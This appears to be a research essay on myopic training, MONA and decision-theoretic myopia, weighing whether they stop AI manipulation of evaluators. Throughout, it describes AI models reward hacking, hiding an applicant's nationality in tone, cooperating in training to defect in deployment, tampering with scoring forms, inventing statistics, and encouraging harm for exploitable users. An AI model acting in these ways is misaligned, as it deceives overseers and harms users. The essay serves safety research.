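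Filan put the argument to Lindner, saying that people can be "reward hacked in our heads". In his version, the evaluator wants the book to sell well, and she may foresee that it will without recognising it as propaganda. The propaganda doesn't have to convince her. Her forecast can be less vivid than in Ngo's version, because she only has to foresee the sales.

Lindner took the argument to be about which policy would be optimal under myopic training, but training doesn't necessarily find that policy. He also expected the set-up for a hack to look odd, which isn't true of the novel's opening. However, Ngo's example starts with the plan in place, with no account of how myopic training would first produce it.

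The evaluator might also protect herself by predicting that the book will contain propaganda without imagining it in detail. Ngo replied that the evaluator would still need to know whether the propaganda helps make the book a bestseller, so she would have to analyse it closely enough to understand its effects. She can't leave out the parts that would manipulate her, because the argument assumes that she can't tell which parts those are. If she could, she could also penalise them under ordinary training, and myopic training would offer no advantage.

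### The rocket and the dilemma

Ngo thought it possible, but pretty unlikely, that an evaluator could forecast precisely enough to reward the early steps of an engineering project, yet too vaguely to reproduce a manipulative output. She may be able to see roughly where a novel is going, and score its opening accordingly, without being able to imagine sentences skilful enough to change her mind. But Ngo argued that engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does. Suppose a model builds a rocket in simulation and makes particular nuts and bolts months before it needs them. The evaluator can reward it for making those parts only if she can foresee that the rocket will require them.

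Accurate forecasts can train a capable model, but they also let its future outputs manipulate the evaluator now. Making the forecasts vague avoids this, but then they can't teach the model plans that depend on details.

The comparison with engineering is open to question, because an engineer can approve a bolt that meets a written specification without imagining the finished rocket. This fits Shah's view that people mostly judge by habits and rules of thumb. But a new design may need parts that no specification covers, and then someone has to judge whether the design will work. The dilemma is most serious for models that invent new strategies, which are the ones Ngo had in mind.

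Ngo's argument is also more worrying for persuasion than for concealment. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by sending out ransomware, and that learns under ordinary training to compress the malicious code so that a scanner doesn't detect it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra approval, because the evaluator has no reason to think that compressed code is better, even if she has never considered the risk. The same is true of other tricks that depend on the evaluator not noticing them, which gain nothing from her forecast. But propaganda works by influencing what she thinks, so imagining it could have some of the same effect as reading it.

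### Waiting for the whole trajectory

Evaluators could rely less on forecasts by waiting before they score. Shah suggested letting the agent complete a whole trajectory, or sequence of actions, and then giving each action a separate approval score. Ngo called this semi-myopia. The training algorithm is still myopic, because each action gets credit only from its own score, but the evaluator has seen what the actions led to.

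This makes her task easier and can expose bad intentions. If a model's plan changes a lot when she starts paying more attention, the original plan may well have been manipulative, and she can give it a lower score afterwards.

However, semi-myopia also gives manipulation time to work before the rater scores anything. Suppose she waits until she has read all ten weekly reports. The first four promote the worthless measure of programme quality, and by the fifth she believes in it. She then gives the first four high marks for introducing a measure she now thinks is useful, and training reinforces all of them. Ngo pointed out that the evaluator is then doing the same credit assignment as ordinary training. If a series of actions convinces her that the result is excellent, each action gets a high score, even though no reward passes from one step to another.

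Shah agreed that an evaluator worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before scoring. Ngo concluded that semi-myopia would reduce the loss of capability but be more open to manipulation. The value of this tradeoff depends on whether people can give approval without estimating consequences, which was Ngo's main disagreement with Shah.

Waiting for outcomes before scoring may still help against manipulation within a single output. Liang and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by showing evaluators simulated outcomes of an AI system's actions. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal, but for future superhuman models they expect it to be safer to keep approval based on foresight and address sycophancy in other ways, because feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking.

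### Evaluators stronger than the model

Shah's answer to the dilemma was to make the evaluator more capable than the model. In iterated amplification, the evaluator breaks a hard question into easier ones, and AI systems help her answer them. In debate, the judge and one debater can together evaluate the other debater. The evaluator may be slow, which is a reason to train a faster model, but the model never has to be more capable than she is. It could still be superhuman, and could find new strategies as long as the evaluator would have found them too. Shah conceded that designers who want a model more capable than its evaluator shouldn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training, if it is better at all.

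A stronger evaluator could make manipulation rarer, but Ngo asked whether myopic training adds anything. He argued that an evaluator who watched carefully during ordinary training could notice any bad behaviour that she could notice during myopic training. Myopic training might be useful for committing evaluators to pay attention, but Ngo doubted that anyone would adopt it for that reason, because working out the likely results of every action takes so much effort.

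Better forecasting alone might make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues consider an evaluator in their loan task who bases her approval on a prediction market. The model could hide the applicant's nationality, which is off limits, in its summary. Traders might notice this and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the designers would object. The evaluator would then approve the summary and reinforce a hack she didn't understand. The team did not test this scenario experimentally, but it suggests that a stronger evaluator needs to be good at recognising unwanted behaviour as well as predicting rewards.

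### Manipulation without a grab for power

Turner doubted that many separate approvals would add up to a dangerous policy. He also asked why a chain of manipulative outputs should lead an agent to seek power, since it can manipulate someone without doing so. Ngo replied that for an agent to be competitive, its evaluator has to score actions by how much they help it reach valuable situations. Power helps with that, so the evaluator will tend to reward actions that increase the agent's power. She could refuse to approve unauthorised power-seeking, but a reward function could penalise it just as well if she were equally able to notice it. Turner thought this last claim was probably the crux of their disagreement.

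Another commenter suggested that searching every possible action for the one with the most approval might turn up something like taking over the world, depending on how designers define approval. More realistic agents would probably just manipulate the evaluator and her immediate surroundings, which would be much less dangerous but still manipulation. Turner's doubt is therefore a better reason to expect no catastrophe than to expect honest reports.

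### Approval based on outcomes

In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes, again using the two-step loan task. In the successful version, a language model rated the summary. For this test, the team instead gave the summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model handled the second step, the model in training had no incentive to coordinate with its future self.

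The model quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to the tone, so nationality affected its decisions without being explicitly mentioned. Swapping the nationalities on the applications confirmed this effect.

Two summaries from the main loan experiment show how tone can convey this information. Both applicants earn $61,468 a year and spend $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary describes these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. The summary for an otherwise identical English applicant warns that the same figures leave very little disposable income and need careful consideration, but neither summary gives nationality as a reason.

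This is probably the closest the paper comes to persuasion, because the wording of one output sways whoever acts on it. Hacking didn't always require long-term planning. In a follow-up analysis, ordinary training on the loan task first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and only later produced a better one that relied on coordination.

Demski had noticed the general problem in the discussion of Ngo's essay. An agent that collects berries and needs a person's approval for each step gains nothing by building infrastructure to fool her later, because she won't approve of the building. That protection disappears if the scores come from a system that plans ahead to win approval. Demski saw no significant difference between far-sighted Q-learning and training an agent myopically to imitate it. He suggested that a useful concept of myopic training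 should exclude schemes in which small errors in the scores can lead to huge errors in outcomes.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| | How the evaluator arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She predicts whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. | The agent can learn only plans that she could carry out. |
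| 2 | She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. | The agent can learn only steps whose value she can see. |
| 3 | She makes either kind of prediction with help from a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. | The predictor may foresee a high reward without warning her that it comes from a hack. |
| 4 | She finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets. | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without realising it. |
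| 5 | The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she scores the consequences. | This gives up most of MONA's benefits, and prevents only hacks that depend on things the simulator leaves out. |
| 6 | The agent finishes the task in reality, and she repeats the calculations of ordinary training. | The method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. |

The frozen-model experiment, in which the frozen model takes the evaluator's place, shows the problem with the fourth method. Whether Ngo's argument applies to his example of the novel depends on which method the evaluator uses. With the first, she imagines how she would finish the book herself, so her forecast contains no propaganda. With the second, she imagines how the model will continue, and his argument can apply. Ngo also suggested that she might run another copy of the simulation to see how the model's actions play out, which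 is close to the fifth method.

Both sides agree on the direction of the trade-off. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher observed rewards and less safety. In these terms, Ngo claims that designers who want competitive models will have to choose methods near the bottom of the table. Farquhar and colleagues generally favour the second method, but leave finding the best balance in a realistic setting to future work.

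MONA is guaranteed to find the best policy when approval is ideal, and this guarantee also supports part of Ngo's case. When the reward is flawed, the policy that scores best on it may be a hack, and MONA will reproduce that hack. In Camera Dropbox, MONA would have learned to block the camera if the approval had not come from a well-behaved policy. Whether an evaluator's forecast is safe therefore depends on whose future behaviour the evaluator assumes, as well as on how accurate the forecast is.

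*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* provides some evidence about weaker approval by replacing the exact approval calculation with a learned model. The best calibrated version showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It had probably not learned the task well enough. This resembles the safe but incapable side of Ngo's dilemma, although these were pilot runs with a reduced budget in a very simple world, and a better approval model might close the gap.

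In the original programming task, however, MONA beat ordinary training with an evaluator that used the second method and judged only roughly. The evaluator's approval was useful but not accurate enough to reward the hack, so Ngo's dilemma doesn't apply to every task. But the task had only two steps, and its evaluator was about as capable as the starting model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a model that invents strategies its evaluator would struggle to foresee.

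The results therefore support Ngo's view that myopic training offers little protection when approval follows outcomes. They don't establish that useful approval has to follow outcomes, or test whether propaganda that an evaluator has only imagined can change her judgement. Testing that would require having people score the opening of a long work while forecasting the rest, and measuring whether the forecasts changed their opinions.

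## The case for a model that does not reason about later consequences

Ngo and Shah disagreed about what evaluators should score. Hubinger was more worried about a model that already understands how evaluators score it and scores well for reasons of its own. His proposed safeguard concerns how the model chooses its outputs.

The risk he had in mind is deceptive alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, defines a deceptively aligned system as one that pursues a long-horizon goal different from what people want, knows the goal differs, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. Such a system can behave well whenever someone is evaluating it. For example, the foundation's assistant might have the goal of steering grant money to one programme. If it slants its reports straight away, the rater marks them down and training changes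 the assistant. So it writes honest reports until the marking stops, then slants them.

This plan makes sense only if the assistant cares about the future, because each honest report gives up a small gain now for the sake of later reports. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, therefore treats non-myopia as a requirement for deceptive alignment. An assistant indifferent to everything after the current report would have no reason to wait. It would slant its first report, and if the rater noticed, training could correct it.

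The paper also finds some reassurance in pre-training. A model learns to predict text, which doesn't directly reward it for caring about the long term, so making it non-myopic would take an extra step in training. But human writing comes from people who plan far ahead, so a model that predicts it well has to understand long-term planning even if it has no long-term goals of its own.

The argument doesn't cover deception that is rewarded immediately. The DeepMind document points out that a deceptively aligned model can do better in training than an aligned one by deceiving its overseers into giving positive feedback. Flattery within a single report is rewarded in this way.

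### Why inspect the model

Scoring an assistant's behaviour can't show whether it is honest because it is short-sighted or because it is waiting for a better time to deceive. In the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger said that encouraging myopia through behavioural incentives was likely to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a better understanding of which kinds of model the training process tends to favour. He cited work by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives. He preferred a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer examines the model's internal workings and penalises signs of unacceptable reasoning, instead of waiting for an input that triggers bad behaviour.

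Looking directly for deception might fail, because a deceptive model has a reason to hide it. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggests checking instead for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify, such as myopia. A myopic model, in this sense, chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than for its consequences. The standard he mentions is closeness to HCH, an idealised human who answers questions with the help of many copies of the same arrangement. An overseer who could read the assistant's reasoning would check whether it judges draft reports by how close they are to what HCH would write or by their predicted effects.

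Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), later built a larger plan around this check in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. He proposed describing a simple, natural class of agents that are capable but never deceptive, and guiding a model into that class before it is able to deceive anyone. Further training would have to keep it there. The check would never need to catch a model that was hiding something, but Hubinger guessed that developing the check would be the hardest part.

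### Bargains between copies

An overseer needs to know what to look for, and time-limited myopia is the obvious candidate. *Open Problems with Myopia* tests it with a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. Refraining from pressing the button stands for deception. It describes four ways a time-limited agent might refrain anyway.

The first involves superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason in the same way will make the same choice. The agents in successive episodes are nearly identical, and they know it. If they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessor to have chosen as it does therefore sees a gain of 9 from refraining, and that gain arrives in its own episode. (The essay says at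 this point that such agents might "press the button", but its argument requires them to refrain.)

The first agent in the series has no predecessor, so it would do better by pressing. But it may not know that it is first. If it assigns probability p to having a predecessor that chose as it does, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10p, which is negative when p exceeds 10%.

The same bargain could lead an assistant with time-limited myopia to multi-output manipulation of its rater. In the earlier example, padding a report with praise for the worthless measure lowered that week's mark by 1 point and raised the next week's by 2. If these effects add up and every report is padded, each earns 7 − 1 + 2 = 8, compared with 7 if none is. An assistant that cares only about this week's mark, but assumes that last week's copy reasoned as it does, will pad the report.

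It is less clear what a real model would be bargaining for. The essay suggests continued existence, since a model that fails to deceive might receive a large training update. Another candidate is deployment, which is unlikely for any one copy but could be very valuable to that copy.

### Not knowing which episode it is

A time-limited agent may also be unsure which time step it is in. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that assigns more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000 expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains, so it doesn't press the button, solely to protect its present reward.

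The essay illustrates the effect with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each cell gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the result of what Bob tried to do, and vice versa. Each player's expected payoff is then the average of the two numbers in the cell.

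| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice still cares only about her own payoff, but cooperating is now better for her whatever Bob does. With these numbers, this is true whenever the chance of a swap is above one third.

A model facing raters might be uncertain how far an earlier manipulation has already gone. Suppose that praising the worthless measure loses the model 1 point with a rater who hasn't accepted it and gains 2 points with one who has. If the model remembers nothing of earlier weeks and thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rater has accepted the measure, it will include the praise. It will do this in the early weeks too, which prepares the rater for later reports even though the model doesn't care about them. The essay itself applies this reasoning to a model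 that can't tell training from deployment and behaves deceptively in both because the possible benefit outweighs the loss.

A hostile party could exploit this uncertainty. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post Hubinger co-wrote, imagined a bad agent that simulates a thousand copies of a model and rewards them for a particular action. A model that assigns a high probability to being one of the copies might then take that action in the real world.

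### Debts to an earlier version

The third problem is a form of counterfactual mugging, in which an agent accepts a loss because of what it would have received, or lost, if things had gone differently. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an environment with a STOP button, which ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, and a DEFERENCE button, which costs the agent 1 point and gives the previous episode's agent 10. An agent that already exists seems to do best by pressing STOP, but it might be in a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, which would give it a reason to defer. The past self might not need a full simulation if it can predict its successor's choice another way.

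The equivalent for the foundation would be a deployed assistant that no rater scores any longer. It might consider whether it would exist if it were the kind of assistant that ignored its earlier versions' goals. If one of those versions had the goal of promoting a particular programme, the current one might promote it in return. The manipulation could then appear only after scoring had stopped, in a model whose goals were limited to its current report. This takes much more elaborate reasoning than flattery, and the essay does not estimate how likely a trained model is to reason this way.

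### Short-sighted pursuit of a bad goal

The remaining problem requires no unusual reasoning. An agent can myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. For example, an assistant whose goal is to praise the worthless measure in the current report will do so every week, whatever the effect on later scores.

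A more worrying goal is to do well in the training process itself. A model could pursue this goal myopically and perform very well in training while remaining unsafe. The essay argues that this is unlikely in practice. Such a goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and training improves a model through small local changes. The changes leading to this goal probably wouldn't all improve performance.

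### Making agents less clever

The first three problems arise because the agent is, in a sense, too smart. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", or DDT. An agent that followed it would:

1. defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma;
2. try to cheat on implicit bargains, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
3. never reason about which of several possible agents it is;
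4. refuse counterfactual muggings;
5. never turn itself into a different kind of agent, or create one.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected value, meets the first, second and fourth conditions and perhaps the third. It fails the fifth because agents that keep bargains do better on many problems, so a CDT agent has a reason to turn itself into one.

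One commenter thought DDT might be the best option available, but felt a sense of doom about controlling increasingly capable AI by keeping it stupid in selected ways. They compared this to holding a crocodile's mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are weak. A reply suggested that a DDT agent needn't be stupid by its own standards, since it could see agents that keep implicit bargains as giving up utility for nothing.

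The first commenter also found a gap in the third condition. An agent can be certain about who it is and still believe it is in a simulation. It would need a much more specific belief, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that developers could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected that making an agent follow DDT would be about as hard as aligning it.

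A later comment on the essay was more encouraging about ordinary training methods. As the commenter understood it, policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions according to their reward, teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, if training includes similar enough situations. In the button example, pressing earns 1 point more than refraining in the current episode, whatever the previous agent did, so an update based only on that episode's reward favours pressing. The same reasoning applies to the foundation's assistant, which loses a point for padding whatever last week's copy wrote.

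Selection between whole policies can have the opposite effect. If developers train several models and keep the one with the highest total, a model that always refrains will beat one that always presses. The commenter expected some collusion here. They were also still concerned that a model might come to believe someone else was simulating it, because training might put little or no pressure on that belief. They thought it would be hard to guarantee that a model wouldn't change its own decision theory, since long-term values seem likely to prevail when it reasons at length. All of this assumes that the model seeks reward and isn't protecting some other goal from training.

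### An agent that thinks it influences nobody

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* takes a different approach to decision-theoretic myopia. A time limit needs a number that nobody knows how to choose, because too short a limit makes the agent useless and too long a limit allows deception. The post restricts what the agent thinks it can affect instead. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory, and an LCDT agent makes a decision as follows:

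1. It draws up a causal model of its situation, with arrows from causes to effects and labels on the nodes where an agent makes a decision.
2. On every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, it deletes the last arrow. Its own future decisions count as another agent's.
3. It gives each disconnected decision a fixed set of probabilities, based on its prior belief about how it will act itself.
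4. It picks the action that does best in the altered model.

Suppose the foundation's rater would give a plain report 7 and a flattering one 9, and the assistant's prior is that it writes plain reports 80% of the time. An assistant with time-limited myopia compares 7 with 9 and writes the flattering report, because the score arrives before its horizon ends. An LCDT assistant deletes the arrow in its causal model from the report to the rater's decision. It expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4 whichever report it writes, so flattery gives it no advantage. Channel-limited myopia can therefore remove the motive for single-output persuasion.

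LCDT also removes an agent's motive for doing badly on one output to do better on another. In one of the post's test problems, an agent imitates a human several times. If the agent gets every early attempt wrong, the human copies the agent on the last attempt, which makes that attempt easy. A CDT agent therefore fails the early attempts on purpose. An LCDT agent treats the human's final decision as beyond its influence, so it imitates as well as it can each time.

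Another test is closer to Hubinger's original worry. An agent passes through some training points, where an overseer is watching, and then some deployment points, but can't tell which kind it is at. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating throughout earns nothing. With one point of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p at both expects p + 4p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 5/8, so the agent sometimes cooperates in training in order to defect later. The post gives one third, which is the answer to a classic puzzle with different payoffs. An LCDT agent assumes that its action can't affect the overseer, so it is indifferent about what it does in training but sees a benefit from defecting in deployment, and therefore always defects.

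That is the result intended in the post, because the bad behaviour then also appears in training, where designers can correct it. Hubinger described the purpose of LCDT as producing an agent that defects in deployment exactly when it defects in training, rather than an aligned agent.

### What LCDT gives up

The calculation that stops the assistant from flattering the rater also stops it from trying to satisfy her. If it expects the same mark for every report, it has no reason to prefer an accurate report to a blank page. The post acknowledges that an LCDT agent can't even ask a human to open a door. Koen Holtman pointed out in a comment that if a human supplies the reward, a random policy looks as good to the agent as any other.

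Letting the agent consider some of its influence on people doesn't solve this. The post examines a version that deletes arrows only after they have passed through one other decision, so in principle the assistant could consider the rater's reaction but not what followed from it. Even this version behaves deceptively in the repeated imitation problem.

The post instead suggests giving LCDT agents goals that don't depend on influencing anyone, such as imitating HCH. The assistant would try to write the report that HCH would write, without considering the rater's reaction. It could still know that reports influence raters, and otherwise have an accurate picture of the world, because it deletes the arrows only when it makes a decision. But LCDT describes only a finished agent, and doesn't explain how training on a rater's marks would produce an agent that ignores them.

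LCDT also depends on which parts of the agent's model are labelled as agents. If the agent represents the rater as a mechanism with no part labelled as an agent, LCDT allows it to manipulate her. One reader imagined an agent that accepts that it can't influence people, but has found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that get it what it wants. Holtman noted that a single node in a learned model might represent a large part of the environment, including both people and objects. The post expresses hope that language models already have a concept of agency, since so much of the text they learn from relies on it, but it does not solve the labelling problem.

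The assistant may still be able to bypass the rater even if the labels are correct. A commenter described someone who rewires two buttons before another person chooses between them. The choice is the same but has a different effect, and LCDT permits this because the influence doesn't pass through the other person's decision. The assistant could similarly alter the scoring form so that a 4 is recorded as a 9. Hubinger's co-author replied that an LCDT agent would not try to hide this, since it wouldn't expect hiding it to change anything. The commenter agreed for many cases, but thought that if people corrected the tampering they noticed, only undetected tampering might remain.

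The deleted arrows can also make the agent's expectations absurd. The same commenter gave the example of an agent that considers burning a person's kite. The agent has to assume that the person's options stay the same, so it may predict that they will go on flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this because the distortion arises only when the agent decides and doesn't affect how it learns. The commenter also worried about side effects, since an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that reaches people through the deleted arrows in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger again answered that designers would see this in training.

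Hubinger took one objection more seriously, calling it a real concern. A good simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT assistant would believe that it couldn't influence those parts, so it would reason badly about how to improve its simulation. Hubinger hoped that the assistant could simulate an agent without creating one, but accepted that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

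Holtman had already described a related agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). It acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, so it never starts a project that pays off only after those N steps. People could also exploit its short planning horizon if they ever had to fight it. He considered LCDT and time-limited myopia equally useful for suppressing deception, and both imperfect.

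### Whether powerful goals can be myopic

Other critics doubted that any myopic agent could do the work people most want from advanced AI. In the discussion of evhub's plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher pessimistic about alignment, gave the example of designing a nanosystem that has to work in the physical world for hours or days. The design has to anticipate distant effects, and he thought it made no difference whether the parts of the AI system that produced it were individually short-sighted.

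John Wentworth suggested that Yudkowsky was treating myopia as a property of problems. On this view, a myopic solver can't solve a hard problem that requires looking ahead. If it succeeds by copying HCH, then HCH is looking ahead, and HCH is the part that is dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

Hubinger agreed that the important problems require foresight, but disagreed that the model solving them has to be non-myopic. A model can reason at length about distant consequences to work out what HCH would do, while its goal is only to match HCH's output. Similarly, an assistant could imitate an analyst who plans a year of malaria research, and write the report the analyst would write this week, without caring whether the research is ever finished.

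The commenter dxu, arguing from their understanding of Yudkowsky's views, asked whether any sufficiently powerful objective might be non-myopic. An imitation accurate enough to reproduce the analyst's foresight would also reproduce any tendency the analyst had to deceive, while a less accurate one would probably lose both. On this view, deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, and a simple filter such as myopia can't separate them.

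Hubinger accepted that imitating a deceiver produces deception, so he proposed imitating something that doesn't deceive. His candidate was HCH, which he wanted a model to imitate because HCH would be far too slow to run directly. The assistant's honesty towards its rater would then depend on how honest the imitated person is. If an analyst would flatter the rater to win them over, a copy of that analyst would too, however short-sighted the copy was. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, concluded that myopia wasn't really central to the scheme. He saw it as a way to prevent the copying process from introducing new deception, which still left the problem of finding someone trustworthy enough to copy.

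Hubinger also thought that HCH was probably not capable enough, and that designers would need to give myopic agents more powerful goals. One possibility was AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a human will eventually believe and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. He suspected that myopic models in these roles wouldn't be deceptive but would exploit weaknesses in the human's approval in unsafe ways. He considered this less bad than deception, but still a pretty serious problem.

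## The case that neither safeguard stops persuasion within one output

Even a short-sighted assistant can exploit weaknesses in the rater's approval, because of the order in which things happen when it hands in a report:

1. The rater reads the report.
2. Reading it changes what she believes, and sometimes how strictly she judges.
3. She scores the report in that changed state.
4. The training algorithm updates the assistant on her score.

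Myopic training leaves out the scores of later reports. But any change a report makes in the rater happens before the rater scores that report, so even a horizon of a single output includes it.

Time-limited myopia has the same gap, since an assistant that wants approval still gains by changing the rater's mind before she scores. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme case of a myopic agent that alters its overseer's brain chemistry. Her disapproval of tampering deters the agent only if she scores the action as she would have beforehand. If she scores it after the tampering has worked, she may give it full marks. A slanted paragraph changes her much less, but it is harder to forbid because she has to read a report to score it.

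Farquhar and colleagues accept that this incentive remains under MONA, and leave single-step hacking to other methods. They also mention that such hacking can become more likely if designers let the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the evaluator scores it. This doesn't weaken the protection against multi-step hacks, but it gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the evaluator.

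Channel-limited myopia, as in LCDT, does remove the motive to persuade, though it also removes the motive to satisfy the rater.

### Selection without intention

Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so it can produce persuasive habits even in a model that doesn't want approval and has no view of its rater.

Suppose an assistant answers 60% of factual questions correctly, whether or not it writes in a confident tone. A rater scores each answer 1 if she accepts it and 0 if she rejects it. She accepts 90% of correct answers in either tone, but she is less likely to notice a mistake when the tone is confident.

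| Style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 30% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| Confident | 90% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 |

If the assistant starts out using the confident and plain styles equally often, its average score is 0.72. Confident answers score 0.06 above the average and plain ones 0.06 below, so the updates make confident answers more common. Accuracy stays at 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 31%. The discount factor doesn't appear in the calculation, so setting it to zero doesn't change the result.

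To reach 0.78 in the plain style, the assistant would have to raise its accuracy to 80%, which is probably much harder to learn than a change of tone. Once it has adopted the confident style, it also gains less from becoming more accurate. Ten extra points of accuracy add 0.06 to the expected score of plain answers but only 0.03 to that of confident ones, because the rater already accepts most of the confident mistakes.

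The result depends on the gap between 30% and 60%. If overconfidence made the rater suspicious enough to accept only 20% of wrong confident answers, the confident style would score 0.62 and training would discourage it. Persuasion within one output therefore isn't inevitable, but myopic training does nothing to discourage it when the rater accepts more wrong answers because they sound confident.

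Selection also weakens the protection that channel-limited cognition offers. Training could strengthen an assistant's habit of writing confidently because of its effect on the rater, even if the assistant never considers the rater's mind.

### Raters misled by single answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's judgements. A reward model can learn the weaknesses in those judgements as well as the standards behind them.

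In one task, the model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two ways, once with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues scored each program in training on whether it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

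Each score applied to one output, either an answer with its argument or a whole program. There were no later scores for training to pass back, so myopic training would have had the same objective.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer. For the programs, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

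| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

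The model's accuracy barely rose. Wen and colleagues measured how often wrong outputs were accepted using only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they compared the same items. The pattern resembles the invented example, in which acceptance of wrong answers rises by 30 points but overall approval rises by only 12 because the right answers dilute the effect.

The result didn't come from raters checking the trained model's work less carefully. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The horizon was the same, so the errors in the score probably caused the result.

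The trained model misled people in several ways. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than before, and the evidence it invented for them was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its rater wrote. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

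These raters took no part in the training, so the model had no chance to study them. It learned to satisfy a reward model or a pair of tests, and what it learned also worked on the raters. Selection would produce this result without the model intending to persuade anyone, although the experiment didn't examine the model's aims.

### Training on users' feedback

The model in that study had no information about its raters, but the foundation's assistant writes for the same person every week. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model has information about the person who scores it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Each round of training treated the best-rated conversations as having a thumbs up and the worst-rated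 as having a thumbs down.

Two of their four settings test single-output persuasion directly, because the chatbot wrote one reply and received one score for it. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking or theft and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them to give in. In the political setting, users rated agreement highly. Before training, the chatbot's answers in the therapy setting were almost entirely harmless, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence. In the political setting, it came to endorse even extreme views.

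In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users gave feedback that rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The foundation's assistant could use a rater's known opinions in the same way. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can only learn tricks that work on average. Williams and colleagues expect this to make paid raters somewhat harder to exploit.

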